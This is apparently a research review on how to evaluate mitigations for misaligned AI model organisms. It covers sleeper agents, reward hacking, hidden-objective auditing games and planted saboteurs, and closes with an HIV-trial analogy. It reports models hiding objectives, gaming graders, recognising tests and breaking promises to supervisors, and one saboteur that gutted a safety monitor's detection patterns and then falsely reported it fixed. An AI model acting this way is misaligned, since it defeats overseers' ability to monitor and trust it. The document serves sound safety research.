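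Many organisms are even more fragile. The Llama team also obtained three sleeper agents made by others, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* (2025) describes similar cases, in which small sleeper agents lost their backdoors during training that did not target them, and password-locked models regained strong performance after memorising weak examples. The post warns that organisms may be "shallow" in a way that real scheming would not be.

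This weakens an inference in the 2023 proposal. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that if ordinary training removed the deception from every organism built to act against its developers, that would be evidence that such behaviour is unlikely to arise in practice. It would be good evidence only if the organisms' deception were about as hard to remove as that of a naturally deceptive model.

How firmly a behaviour takes hold may depend partly on when a model learns it. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B. One learned a behaviour through finetuning alone, and the other first went through an extra training stage called midtraining. After further training on harmless, unrelated data, the behaviour lasted better in the version with midtraining. The comparison used only one seed, so it is suggestive at best.

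### What the untreated arm needs

Suppose researchers develop an elaborate method for generating honest answers, finetune a model organism on those answers, and find that it stops sabotaging code. If training it to talk like a pirate would also have stopped the sabotage, the result gives no reason to use the elaborate method. Researchers can't detect this by comparing the treated organism with one that had no further training, because the difference could come from the content of the answers or from further training of any kind.

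A study that treats a finished organism therefore needs an arm that gets unrelated training of equal length. Let *U* be the failure rate of the organism left alone, *G* the rate after unrelated training and *M* the rate after the mitigation. The total improvement splits into two parts:

*U* − *M* = (*U* − *G*) + (*G* − *M*).

Only *G* − *M* is evidence for the content of the mitigation. Epifano (2026) measured both parts in *Correct, Don't Delete*. Epifano finetuned Qwen2.5-14B on a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat until it gave misaligned answers to 28.5 percent of unrelated questions. After 107 more training steps, that rate fell to 2.4 percent in copies trained on correct medical answers and to 14.9 percent in copies trained on ordinary chat. Of the total drop of 26.1 points, ordinary chat accounts for 13.6 and the medical corrections for the other 12.5. A study without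 the chat arm would have attributed all 26.1 points to the corrections, about twice their actual effect.

The mitigation and the unrelated training should match in more than the number of steps. Epifano also matched the number of examples and, roughly, the amount of text the model learned to write. The chat models still refused to answer about twice as often as those trained on corrections, so part of their improvement may come from saying less. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, should also match. In the Llama experiments, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B organisms in under 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as many at a third of that rate. Researchers who carefully tune their mitigation but run the unrelated training on default settings will make the mitigation look better than it is.

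If unrelated training removes the failure completely, the study has a floor effect, and the researchers need a model organism whose failure is harder to remove. It also helps to test the original model, before the failure was planted, because its failure rate is the rate to expect after complete removal.

Treated organisms also need later tests, because backdoors often return. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) has a good design for this. It compares several ways of suppressing a planted behaviour, using the same number of prompts and updates for each. It then trains the treated models again, on either the kind of data that first caused the behaviour or ordinary reasoning problems, and checks whether the behaviour returns. Epifano ran no such test and leaves open whether the corrections removed the misalignment or only suppressed it.

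### A worked case: correcting examples of reward hacking

*Correct, Don't Delete* also includes an experiment on reward hacking. Epifano asked whether developers who find bad examples in their training data should delete them or keep the prompts and replace the bad answers with good ones. The mitigation acts before the model learns the failure, so the treated arms are attempts to build the same organism from cleaner data.

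The data came from School of Reward Hacks, a collection of tasks that a model can game. Most of the tasks have one answer that games the task and one honest answer. Epifano set aside 150 tasks for the final test and 50 for calibration, and used 605 hacking answers for training, mixed with the same number of harmless examples.

Before training the arms, Epifano checked whether the failure would appear. A trial organism had to score at least 20 points above the original model for hacking, on a scale from 0 to 100, and still write coherently. The training recipe that had worked for bad medical advice raised the score by only 17.1 points, so it failed. Epifano then adopted a planned fallback recipe, which raised the score by 44.1 points.

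Epifano also checked the judge, a language model, before reading any answers from the final test. On the calibration tasks, the judge had to separate known hacks from known honest answers without being told which was which. The average scores of the two groups differed by more than 40 points, and at least 80 percent of the answers fell on the correct side of the midpoint. Epifano therefore had evidence for both halves of assay sensitivity before the main experiment began.

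There were four arms, each with three seeds.

| Arm | Share of final-test answers that hacked |
|---|---|
| All 605 hacking answers left in | 71% |
| 151 of them deleted | 71% |
| The same 151 replaced with honest answers | 39% |
| The same 151 deleted, and honest answers to 151 other tasks added | 36% |

The original model hacked in 12 percent of its answers and scored 20.9 on the judge's 100-point scale. The model organism trained on all the hacking examples scored 63.5. Deleting a quarter of those examples changed the organism's score by only 0.2 points. Replacing them instead gave a score 21.0 points lower than deleting them did, with a confidence interval for the difference of 7.9 to 34.0 points.

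Epifano decided in advance to count the result as a success only if replacement undid at least half of the 42.6 points that training had added. The result fell about a third of a point short of that 21.3-point bar, and Epifano commendably reports it as unresolved. The interval excludes zero, so replacement did help, but the reduction could be anywhere from a fifth to four fifths of what training had added.

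The same wide margin weakens the study's claims of similarity. Honest answers to the original tasks and to other tasks gave scores within 1.3 points of each other, but the margin for calling them equivalent was 21.3 points, as large as the benefit. The study also had no arm that replaced the deleted hacks with 151 extra chat examples, so it is unclear whether honest answers to tasks of this kind were needed or whether any additional harmless text would have helped.

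The organism could not be used to test whether correction prevents broader misalignment, because it showed little of it. It hacked constantly, but it gave misaligned answers to Epifano's other questions at most 1.4 percent of the time in any arm, compared with 0.45 percent for the original model. Epifano therefore limits the conclusion to reward hacking. The organism trained on bad medical advice did show broader misalignment. Replacing a quarter of the bad answers in its training data lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 28.5 to 19.5 percent, while deleting them lowered it only to 26.8 percent.

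### Does success on an organism carry over to real models?

Developers do not want to cure organisms for their own sake. They want to know whether a mitigation would work on a model that developed the failure without anyone intending it. The argument that it would has four premises:

1. The mitigation reduces the failure in the organism by more than unrelated training does.
2. It works by changing what a model with this failure would generally have, and not a by-product of how researchers built the organism.
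3. In a real model, the failure would be no harder to change.
4. Developers could apply the mitigation to the real model without knowledge that they have only about the organism.

Researchers can establish the first premise by experiment and partly test the second by varying how they build the organism. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested a mitigation that removes one direction from a model's internal activity. On an organism whose misalignment came entirely from adding a single direction, the mitigation left no misaligned answers in 2,800. It was less effective on models that finetuning had already made misaligned. An organism made by adding one direction is an unusually easy case for a method that removes one. Similarly, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the performance of tools that look for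 hidden behaviour inside models depends strongly on how researchers trained the organism.

The fourth premise, that the bad training examples can be identified, is easy to overlook. Epifano knew which examples were bad, but a developer usually would not. Epifano's most promising method for tracing misalignment to particular examples did very well on the data used to develop it but no better than chance on new data. A language model that read the examples did much better, and 684 of the 685 examples it rated most harmful were bad advice. The premise therefore looks reasonable for blatantly bad examples, but much less so for hacks that only an expert would recognise.

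Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, because nobody has a naturally scheming model to compare with the organisms. Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2023 that the mechanisms might differ and called this "a real risk". In the AXRP interview, Hubinger said that the real case could be more or less durable, and that it is hard to predict which. A mitigation's result on an organism therefore sets neither a lower nor an upper limit on how well it will do in practice.

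One way to make model organisms more realistic is to build them through training that could plausibly happen. For example, the organism that Anthropic built to test audits learned to exploit biases in reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. A failure that arises from plausible training is more likely to have the same cause as a real one. But it is hard to get a high failure rate this way, and researchers who add hints or extra documents to raise the rate make the training less realistic.

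Another reply is to test a mitigation on many organisms that different teams built in different ways. If it works on all of them, its success is unlikely to depend on a quirk of any one. Hubinger and colleagues suggested, for example, producing a behaviour with a prompt, then training it into the weights so that it no longer needs the prompt, and checking whether the results stay the same. Using diverse organisms is the best of the replies, but they have to differ in the respects that matter. Szablewski and colleagues note that researchers typically make organisms by finetuning a finished model on transcripts or synthetic documents. Ten organisms made that way could all be shallow, just as thirty antidepressant trials can all share a flaw in blinding. Results can also differ between organisms. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* tested methods that train organisms to answer more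 consistently. Two of the methods lowered reward hacking in 80 percent of runs, but every method raised sycophancy more often than it lowered it.

Worst-case design tries to avoid the need for organisms to resemble real models by making them harder to fix than any real model would be. A mitigation that fixes such an organism should then work on real models too. A reader of *Three types of model organism* objected that merely hoping for this is a poor attitude to security, and the author agreed that researchers need a good reason to think the organism is harder. Such reasons are hard to find. The models in *Sleeper Agents* looked like a worst case for safety training until pirate training worked on most of the Llama versions. How hard an organism is to deal with can also depend on the technique. Redwood Research notes that simple probes of a model's internal activity can catch sleeper agents,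 including ones that safety training had failed to fix.

For reward hacking, researchers don't have to rely on these replies, because models in public use already hack. Redwood Research proposes collecting a few examples of hacking from such a model, training against them, and measuring whether the model hacks less in general or only on similar tasks. Because these models learned to hack unaided, researchers could also use them to check the organisms. They could rank several mitigations by effectiveness on each kind of model and compare the rankings. If the rankings agreed, researchers would have some reason to trust organisms for failures that nobody has yet seen in the wild, though scheming could still differ from hacking in ways that matter.

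## Checking that an evaluation can detect the failure

Model organisms can also serve as positive controls for evaluations. A lab that has built a model it knows to be a saboteur can give it to its evaluators without telling them what it is, and see whether they notice. If they don't, a clean result from them on an ordinary model is only weak evidence that the model isn't a saboteur.

Evaluations also need negative controls, which are models or transcripts without the failure. Without them, an evaluator could get a perfect score by calling every model a saboteur.

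### How far a clean result should lower suspicion

If an evaluation raises no false alarms, a clean result multiplies the odds that a model has the failure by 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance that the evaluation catches a model with the failure:

| Suspicion beforehand | After a clean result, if *s* is 60% | After a clean result, if *s* is 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29% | 1% |
| 20% | 9% | 0.25% |
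| 5% | 2% | 0.05% |

If the evaluation also flags a share *f* of models without the failure, a clean result multiplies the odds of the failure by (1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*), and a flag multiplies them by *s*/*f*. A few false alarms hardly change the figures in the table, but they greatly weaken the evidence from a flag. If *s* is 60 percent and *f* is 10 percent, a flag raises the probability of the failure from 5 percent to only 24 percent, so the model still probably doesn't have it.

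Five evaluations that each catch 60 percent of bad models would together catch about 99 percent if they were independent, but evaluations rarely are, because they tend to miss the same bad models.

Researchers also have to estimate *s*. If they plant the failure in six models and catch all six, they can be 95 percent confident that *s* is above 60 percent, at least for failures like the planted ones. To be equally confident that *s* is above 99 percent, they would have to catch 299 out of 299.

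### The auditing game

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human investigators on a model with a hidden objective. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from reward models instead of pleasing people. They taught it that reward models have 52 biases, all invented, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

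Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three had its weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model through an API and did not find the objective despite extensive efforts.

This is good evidence that skilled people can find a hidden objective if they have enough access. It is weaker evidence that the API team failed because of its limited access, since if one of the four teams was going to fail regardless of access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the API team.

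AI agents can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent found the objective in 13 percent of attempts, and in 42 percent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were key to winning, which supports the idea that access matters. But the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate may be too high. Another agent, built to look for any worrying behaviour, found seven of ten planted behaviours. With a sample of only ten, the true detection rate could be between about 35 and 93 percent.

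One technique the human teams used was to have the model write the user's next message. The model had been trained to hide its objective when responding as the assistant, but not when imitating a user, and the user messages it wrote sometimes revealed the objective.

That technique failed on an open copy of the organism. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the organism with Llama 3.3 70B and trained it to resist interrogation. It then almost never confessed, even when the automated interrogator already knew the secret. In the original game, the model revealed something about its biases in 1.2 percent of the user messages it imitated and in 11.4 percent of the samples in which it continued a third-person description of itself. On the Llama copy, neither technique revealed anything in 100 samples each. The result for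 imitated user messages could be chance, since a 1.2 percent rate would produce no revelations in 100 samples about 30 percent of the time. Chance can't explain the result for third-person descriptions, because an 11.4 percent rate would almost always produce at least one revelation in 100 samples.

The researchers found one internal feature, a recurring pattern in the model's activity, that activated when the model exploited a bias. In ordinary Llama, the same feature responds mainly to technical subjects such as chemistry. The researchers ran no auditing game on the copy, so nobody knows whether an investigator who had not been told the secret would have recognized the feature's significance.

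### An audit with three saboteurs

Anthropic audits a model's alignment before releasing it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a lighter version of that audit on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The other two, benign models with related finetuning, served as negative controls.

An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with each model. A researcher who does the same job in the real audits then reviewed the results for two hours and classified all five models correctly. The researcher put the probability of sabotage above 97 percent for each saboteur and below 50 percent for each benign model. In one incriminating transcript, a user asked for help with a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. The model emptied the lists of patterns that the monitor used to recognise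 deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

Working alone, the automated agent exposed only the most blatant saboteur. It usually flagged the other saboteurs' behavior in individual transcripts but left this evidence out of its overall report. The other saboteurs' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models, which also misbehaved occasionally and erratically.

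The choice of negative controls therefore made a large difference. Released versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave much less than either benign model. If the researchers had used a released version as the negative control, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs, and the automated agent would have looked good enough to work without a human. A negative control should resemble the positive ones in everything except the failure, including any general oddness that finetuning causes.

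The audit caught all three saboteurs, but that result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 37 percent. The saboteurs were also easy to catch, as the paper's title indicates. The researchers had not trained them to evade an audit, and all three sometimes did things that no honest mistake could explain. If a model only worked slightly below its ability, no single transcript would prove sabotage, and the researchers say their automated agents are not yet good at investigating that kind of sabotage.

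### Calibrating evaluations with planted faults

Software engineers check a set of tests by inserting bugs into a program and counting how many the tests catch, a method called mutation testing. An informal proposal from 2026 would apply this method to alignment evaluations. Researchers would finetune models to have particular faults, such as sycophancy or a hidden trigger, and report the share that an evaluation catches. They would also vary how often each fault appears, for example from 5 to 50 percent of answers, and plot how the chance of detection rises with frequency.

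Suppose an evaluation has 100 questions and flags any model that gives five or more sycophantic answers. A normal model gives such answers 2 percent of the time, so it has a 5 percent chance of being flagged. A model with a planted rate of 5 percent has a 56 percent chance of being flagged, and one with a planted rate of 10 percent has a 98 percent chance. A lab could report that its evaluation reliably detects sycophancy at 10 percent but not at 5, which is more informative than reporting only that its model passed.

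*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplies much of what such a calibration would need. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

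An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. With conversation alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58 percent.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. On models that learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the agent succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs with its best tool. On models that learned it from conversations and had the stronger training, the agent averaged 22.2 percent across all tools, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. If a failed search counted as a clean result, it would lower a 50 percent suspicion that a model had the behaviour to 12 percent at the 86.6 percent success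 rate, but only to 44 percent at the 22.2 percent rate. An evaluator who calibrated on the easier models and then failed to find the behaviour in a model like the harder ones would be far too confident that it was absent.

The benchmark is less informative about false alarms. The agent always makes ten guesses and succeeds if any is right, so its success rate doesn't show how often it would flag a model that has no hidden behavior. Some tools probably make false alarms more common. When the researchers altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, the models often reported misalignment they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3 percent.

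A more basic objection is that planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues raise this themselves, because narrow finetuning changes a small and readable part of a model, while a fault that emerged from ordinary training might be more diffuse. Treutlein and colleagues similarly suspect that their saboteur models confessed only because of how the models were trained. Positive controls also can't include faults that never show in any test, because researchers confirm that they have planted a fault by watching the model misbehave.

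If planted faults are easier to find than real ones, an evaluation that catches 60 percent of planted faults will catch less than 60 percent of real ones. A failed control also becomes more damaging, because an evaluation that misses even the easier faults needs fixing whatever real ones are like. But planted faults might instead be harder to find. The *AuditBench* models were specially trained to conceal theirs, whereas some models that learn to reward hack write their intention to cheat in their reasoning.

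The software analogy is also limited because a model, unlike an ordinary program, may detect that it is being tested. The 2026 proposal therefore includes a harder check, in which researchers train a model to pass the evaluation while misbehaving in other situations. If that training succeeds, a pass shows only that the model behaves well on the evaluation.

### Tests and judges that measure the wrong thing

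Some evaluations fail for mundane reasons that a simple control would reveal. For example, the UK AI Security Institute dropped a cipher test because most open models scored zero. Asking the models to decode a harmless sentence in the same cipher would have shown whether they could read the cipher.

Other tests had the opposite fault and flagged answers that showed no misalignment. Golechha and colleagues found that the original judge for a question about goals marked empty or evasive answers as misaligned, including "I do not have goals", a common reply from open models. On another test, helpful safety advice scored 17 out of 100 for alignment because it mentioned firearms, and anything under 20 counted as misaligned. The judge for the monitor test classified garbled text in a model's private reasoning as strategic thinking. The researchers replaced all the judges with a single stricter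 one, instructed to flag only clear signs such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. This removes false alarms, but a strict judge could also miss subtle misalignment, so it needs testing on answers known to be misaligned as well as on gibberish.

An imperfect judge doesn't necessarily ruin a comparison between arms. Let *h* be the share of misaligned answers that the judge flags and *b* the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. If the true failure rate is *p*, the measured rate is

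*hp* + *b*(1 − *p*).

When *h* and *b* are the same in both arms, the measured difference is (*h* − *b*) times the true difference. A judge that catches 80 percent of misaligned answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones turns a true drop of 20 points into a measured drop of 15, which is still easy to see.

A mitigation can appear to work because it changes the judge's errors. Reinforcement learning sometimes makes models write gibberish, which the judge can mistake for misalignment. Suppose that no model in either arm is misaligned, but the untreated models write enough gibberish for the judge to flag 10 percent of their answers, while the treated models write less and the judge flags 2 percent. The mitigation will appear to have prevented most of the misalignment, even though there was none.

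Judge settings can also change the measured rate on the same answers. In *Position*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues had language models rescore answers for alignment from 0 to 100. On one set, the misalignment rate was 26.9 percent when only scores below 30 counted as misaligned and 42 percent when a score of exactly 30 also counted, because the judge had given that round number to about 15 percent of the answers. When each answer's score was instead an average of the scores the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities, the rate was 32.7 percent under either rule. On another set, changing both the rule and the judge moved the rate from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

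A shift that large could hide or imitate the effect of many mitigations, so researchers should not compare their treated models with untreated models scored in someone else's study. Within a study, they should fix the judge and the threshold before they see the results.

The 3.7 to 12.9 percent came from a negative control in which Gupta and colleagues finetuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture, with nothing harmful in the data. With the weighted scoring, 5.9 percent of the model's coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A model finetuned on harmless answers with a scatological theme reached 4.5 percent. For comparison, earlier researchers reported 4.0 percent after finetuning on malicious code.

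A misalignment rate of about 5 percent after harmful finetuning is therefore weak evidence that the harmful content caused it. A mitigation aimed at that content might have almost nothing to remove, even though the untreated rate is above zero. The rates after harmless finetuning come from one small model, and the judge's false positives may account for part of them. Scoring the original Llama's answers the same way would show how much the finetuning added.

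Gupta and colleagues also tested probes meant to detect deception from a model's internal activity. Their negative controls were false statements that deceive nobody, such as sarcasm, answers in a game of "wrong answers only" and an actor's line in a rehearsal. The probes flagged 87 to 100 percent of these as deceptive. False alarm rates were lower, below 36 percent, on translations and paraphrases of lies. A mitigation that only made a model less sarcastic could therefore appear to reduce deception.

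An evaluation can have such problems even when its automated judge agrees closely with people. DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios, reports 97.1 percent agreement with humans, but in 27 of them at least one version of the prompt left out a fact the model needed. In one, a client asks the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation during a tax audit. The judge is given the fact that the client never made the donation, but the prompt omits it, so a model that helps in good faith looks dishonest.

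### When the model recognises the test

All these controls assume that a model behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into problems with this assumption in their 2025 study of scheming, described in The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as lying, withholding information or deliberately doing badly on a test. Then they evaluated the models in more than 180 environments, most of them unlike those used in training.

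In the study, o3 acted covertly in 13.0 percent of cases before the training and o4-mini in 8.7 percent. Afterwards the rates were 0.4 and 0.3 percent. Drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance, and the baseline rates show that the tests could detect covert actions in the untreated models.

But the training also made the models more likely to write in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks and rarer when they added them, so recognising the test affected the result.

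Suppose a model never acts covertly when it recognises a test, but acts covertly 20 percent of the time when it doesn't recognise one. If it recognises 35 percent of tests before training, its measured rate of covert action will be 0.65 × 20, or 13 percent. If training raises recognition to 98 percent and changes nothing else, the measured rate will fall to 0.02 × 20, or 0.4 percent. In this example, the increase in recognition alone produces o3's two rates, and the model behaves no better when it thinks the situation is real.

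That is an extreme case, and nothing suggests that recognition explains the whole fall. To find out how much it explains, researchers can remove the remarks in both arms and compare the rates again. Any remaining difference is better evidence that the training changed the models' behaviour, although a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. The researchers themselves warned that training could remove scheming or merely teach a model to conceal it, and wrote that "both outcomes look the same from the outside", as quoted in eWeek's *AI Might ‘Scheme’ Less Thanks to This OpenAI Research*.

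Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found weaker evidence of the same effect. They added various openings to the system prompt of an Olmo 32B model that had learned to reward-hack. Telling the model it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. In the test where a model can disrupt a monitor, every answer whose reasoning mentioned being tested was scored as aligned. The researchers tried only two models, with small samples, and are not confident in the effect.

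For example, an employee pressed one of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs to deploy another model outside the company without authorisation. In its private reasoning, the saboteur recalled its goal of harming Anthropic, wondered whether the request was a trap, and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then refused firmly, and an evaluator who saw only its actions would have scored them as exemplary.

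Evaluators can therefore measure recognition directly, alongside misbehaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models on whether they could distinguish evaluations from real use and whether they would sabotage safety research. Researchers running a mitigation study should report recognition for each arm, since a rise in the treated arm makes a fall in misbehaviour harder to interpret.

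The search for test scenarios can create another difference between the arms. Anthropic warns that it tailors the details of its failure-eliciting scenarios to the models it is working with, so other models may fail less partly because nobody found the version that would make them fail. If researchers refine their scenarios on untreated models, even a useless mitigation may seem to help, because small changes from the extra training could prevent a finely tuned scenario from eliciting the failure. Repeating the search from scratch on the treated models would make the comparison fairer.

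### Measuring whether a model serves the grader

A model can also pass an evaluation by doing what the evaluator wants, but only because it expects a grader (whatever process scores its output) to reward that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards good behaviour, a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model look alike.

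To separate them, the researchers at OpenAI and Apollo change what the model believes about the grader. Simply stating the grader's wishes in the prompt works poorly, because models may suspect a test. One model sided with users over the grader on the grounds that this was what graders would reward. The researchers therefore use synthetic document finetuning on two copies of the model. One copy learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learns the reverse. Then

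gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader favours them − rate when users favour them.

A large positive gap means the model's style follows the grader. No style is more correct than another, so nothing else should make the two copies differ.

The researchers needed positive controls to arrive at this design. They trained three model organisms from GPT-OSS 120B, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. An early version of the method taught each organism about only one party's preference, and each organism's behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party it was. The organisms' reasoning showed why. For example, one that aimed to please the leadership read that European law required comprehensions and concluded that the leadership would want to comply. Without organisms whose aims they knew, the researchers could have mistaken these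 similar shifts for a finding about reward-seeking. When they instead taught the organisms that two parties had conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified which party each organism aimed to please on a set of short Python tasks.

They also tested it on models that Redwood Research had independently trained to reward hack. On GPT-OSS 120B, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the gap changed far less for a Kimi K2.5 model. This fits Redwood's view that the Kimi model had learned the hacking less deeply.

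Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to versions of o3 saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish its task.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty |
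|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. On the coding-style questions, the gap in the grader's favour also tended to grow during training, while gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The gaps between other parties act as a negative control, because they suggest that the model had not just become more responsive to documents about anyone's preferences.

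The promise results have limits. With the early version, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they made honesty more prominent in general. Each rate is based on about 300 attempts, and the error bars do not include variation between finetuning runs. The models also had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

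Even so, the late version of o3 would look fairly honest in an evaluation if it believed that honesty earned the reward, but would break its promise most of the time if it believed otherwise. If a study tested a mitigation only when the model believed honesty was rewarded, the mitigation would have little dishonesty to reduce, and the study could miss most of what the model was willing to do.

Mitigation researchers could use the same method on both treated and untreated models. If only the treated models kept their promises after learning that the grader rewarded breaking them, the mitigation would have changed more than the models' behaviour under a grader that rewards honesty. However, the extra finetuning might weaken the mitigation, as unrelated training does to many planted backdoors. To check for this, researchers would also need to finetune copies of both sets of models on neutral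 documents.

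## Judging a mitigation when no untreated model can be compared

Most models in these studies are small enough to train several times, with and without a mitigation. A company that has just finished training a frontier model usually has only one version, with all the mitigations already in it.

Cost is one reason a company may have no untreated model to compare. A second full training run would use as much computing power as the first and produce a model the company could not sell. That model might also be dangerous. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face while taking tests, and a model of similar ability with no safety training could do more harm if it got out of its test environment.

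A company may also apply mitigations throughout training, by filtering the pretraining text, adding documents about good character and rewarding honesty during reinforcement learning, and then write a careful system prompt. It is then unclear which of these an "untreated" model should lack. A model without any of them would probably also be less helpful and worse at following instructions, so the two arms would differ in much more than safety.

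These obstacles don't always prevent a comparison. Anthropic trained a misaligned model the size of Claude Opus for its research on reward-seeking. A company that wants to test one new mitigation can also use the add-on trial described in the FDA's E10 guidance, in which every patient gets the standard treatment and some also get the new drug. Both arms would get the existing safety training, and one would also get the new mitigation. This design doesn't require an untreated model, but it works only if the existing training leaves some failures to prevent, and it shows only what the new mitigation adds to that training.

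### How PURPOSE 1 managed without a placebo group

HIV researchers have had to solve a similar problem with pre-exposure prophylaxis, medicine that people without HIV take to avoid infection. The established daily pill, F/TDF, lowers the risk by around 90 to 95 percent if people take it as directed, according to *Challenges in estimating the counterfactual placebo HIV incidence rate* (Kansiime, Hansen and colleagues, 2024). Giving volunteers a placebo instead would leave them unprotected against a serious disease. A non-inferiority trial against the pill can need more than 15,000 person-years of follow-up (one person followed for one year), which is usually impractical.

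The PURPOSE 1 trial, published in 2024, tested lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection, in adolescent girls and young women in South Africa and Uganda. The researchers randomly assigned participants to lenacapavir, F/TDF or a newer pill called F/TAF. They used the people screened for the trial to estimate how many participants would have caught HIV with no drug.

The trial had HIV test results for 8,094 people who were not using PrEP and had not had an HIV test in the previous three months. Of these, 504 had HIV, and a further blood test classed 92 of the infections as recent. If this test classes an infection as recent for about six months after it happens, 92 recent infections correspond to about 184 a year among the 7,590 people without HIV, or 2.4 per 100. The trial's own estimate was 2.41 per 100 person-years, with a confidence interval from 1.82 to 3.19.

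| Group | Infections | Person-years | Infections per 100 person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PrEP (estimated from screening) | | | 2.41 |
| F/TAF | 39 | 1,932 | 2.02 |
| F/TDF | 16 | 949 | 1.69 |
| Lenacapavir | 0 | 1,939 | 0 |

At the estimated background rate, about 47 people in the lenacapavir group would have caught HIV, and none did. A useless drug would have at least a 5 percent chance of that result only if the true background rate were about 0.15 per 100 person-years or lower, which would make the estimate more than 15 times too high. The estimate therefore did not need to be very accurate to show that the drug worked.

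Comparing the newer pill, F/TAF, only with the older one, F/TDF, would not have been enough. The infection rate on F/TAF was not significantly below the background estimate. Without that estimate, F/TAF might have seemed about as good as a pill known to work, because its infection rate was 1.2 times the rate on F/TDF, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 2.14. This interval is too wide to pass a strict non-inferiority margin, but a larger trial with the same participant behaviour could have passed. Blood samples showed that most participants in both pill groups were taking fewer than two tablets a week, which is largely why the pills performed alike.

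Lenacapavir prevented more infections than F/TDF, so the randomised comparison alone would have shown that it worked, though not how many infections it prevented compared with no drug. The researchers could not count on this result when they planned the trial. If everyone had taken their F/TDF, both groups might have had hardly any infections, and *Comparing Approaches for Estimating Counterfactual HIV Incidence* notes that such results are hard to interpret. They could mean that both drugs work or that few participants would have caught HIV anyway.

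Two checks support the background estimate. Chlamydia, gonorrhoea and trichomonas infections were about equally common in all three groups, at 48 to 51 per 100 person-years, so the lenacapavir group had not avoided HIV by having safer sex. In *Background HIV Incidence in PURPOSE 1 and 2 PrEP Trials*, Parienti (2025) estimated an infection rate of 2.57 per 100 person-years among participants who took too few pills to be protected. This is close to the 2.41 from screening, although the calculation assumed that fewer than two doses a week gave no protection.

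The comparison with the background infection rate was still not randomised. *Clinical Recommendation for the Use of Injectable Lenacapavir as HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis* (Patel, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) rated it at serious risk of bias but had high certainty in the result because the effect was so large. It also reports two infections identified in the lenacapavir group after the main analysis, one in a participant who had stopped the injections.

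After the blinded phase ended, participants could choose to take lenacapavir. *Zero HIV Acquisitions With Twice‐Yearly Subcutaneous Lenacapavir for PrEP* (Kiwanuka, Malahleha and colleagues, 2026) reports no infections in the first 52 weeks of this extension. Estimating how many infections the drug prevented in that time requires a background rate from outside the extension, and the rate measured at screening gets older every year.

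### Constancy

Anyone who uses an old figure as a baseline assumes constancy, meaning that the figure still holds in the new study. *Study design approaches for future active-controlled HIV prevention trials* (Donnell, Kansiime and colleagues, 2024) describes six ways to make up for a missing placebo group. Three take an infection rate from an earlier time or from other people, and all three depend on constancy.

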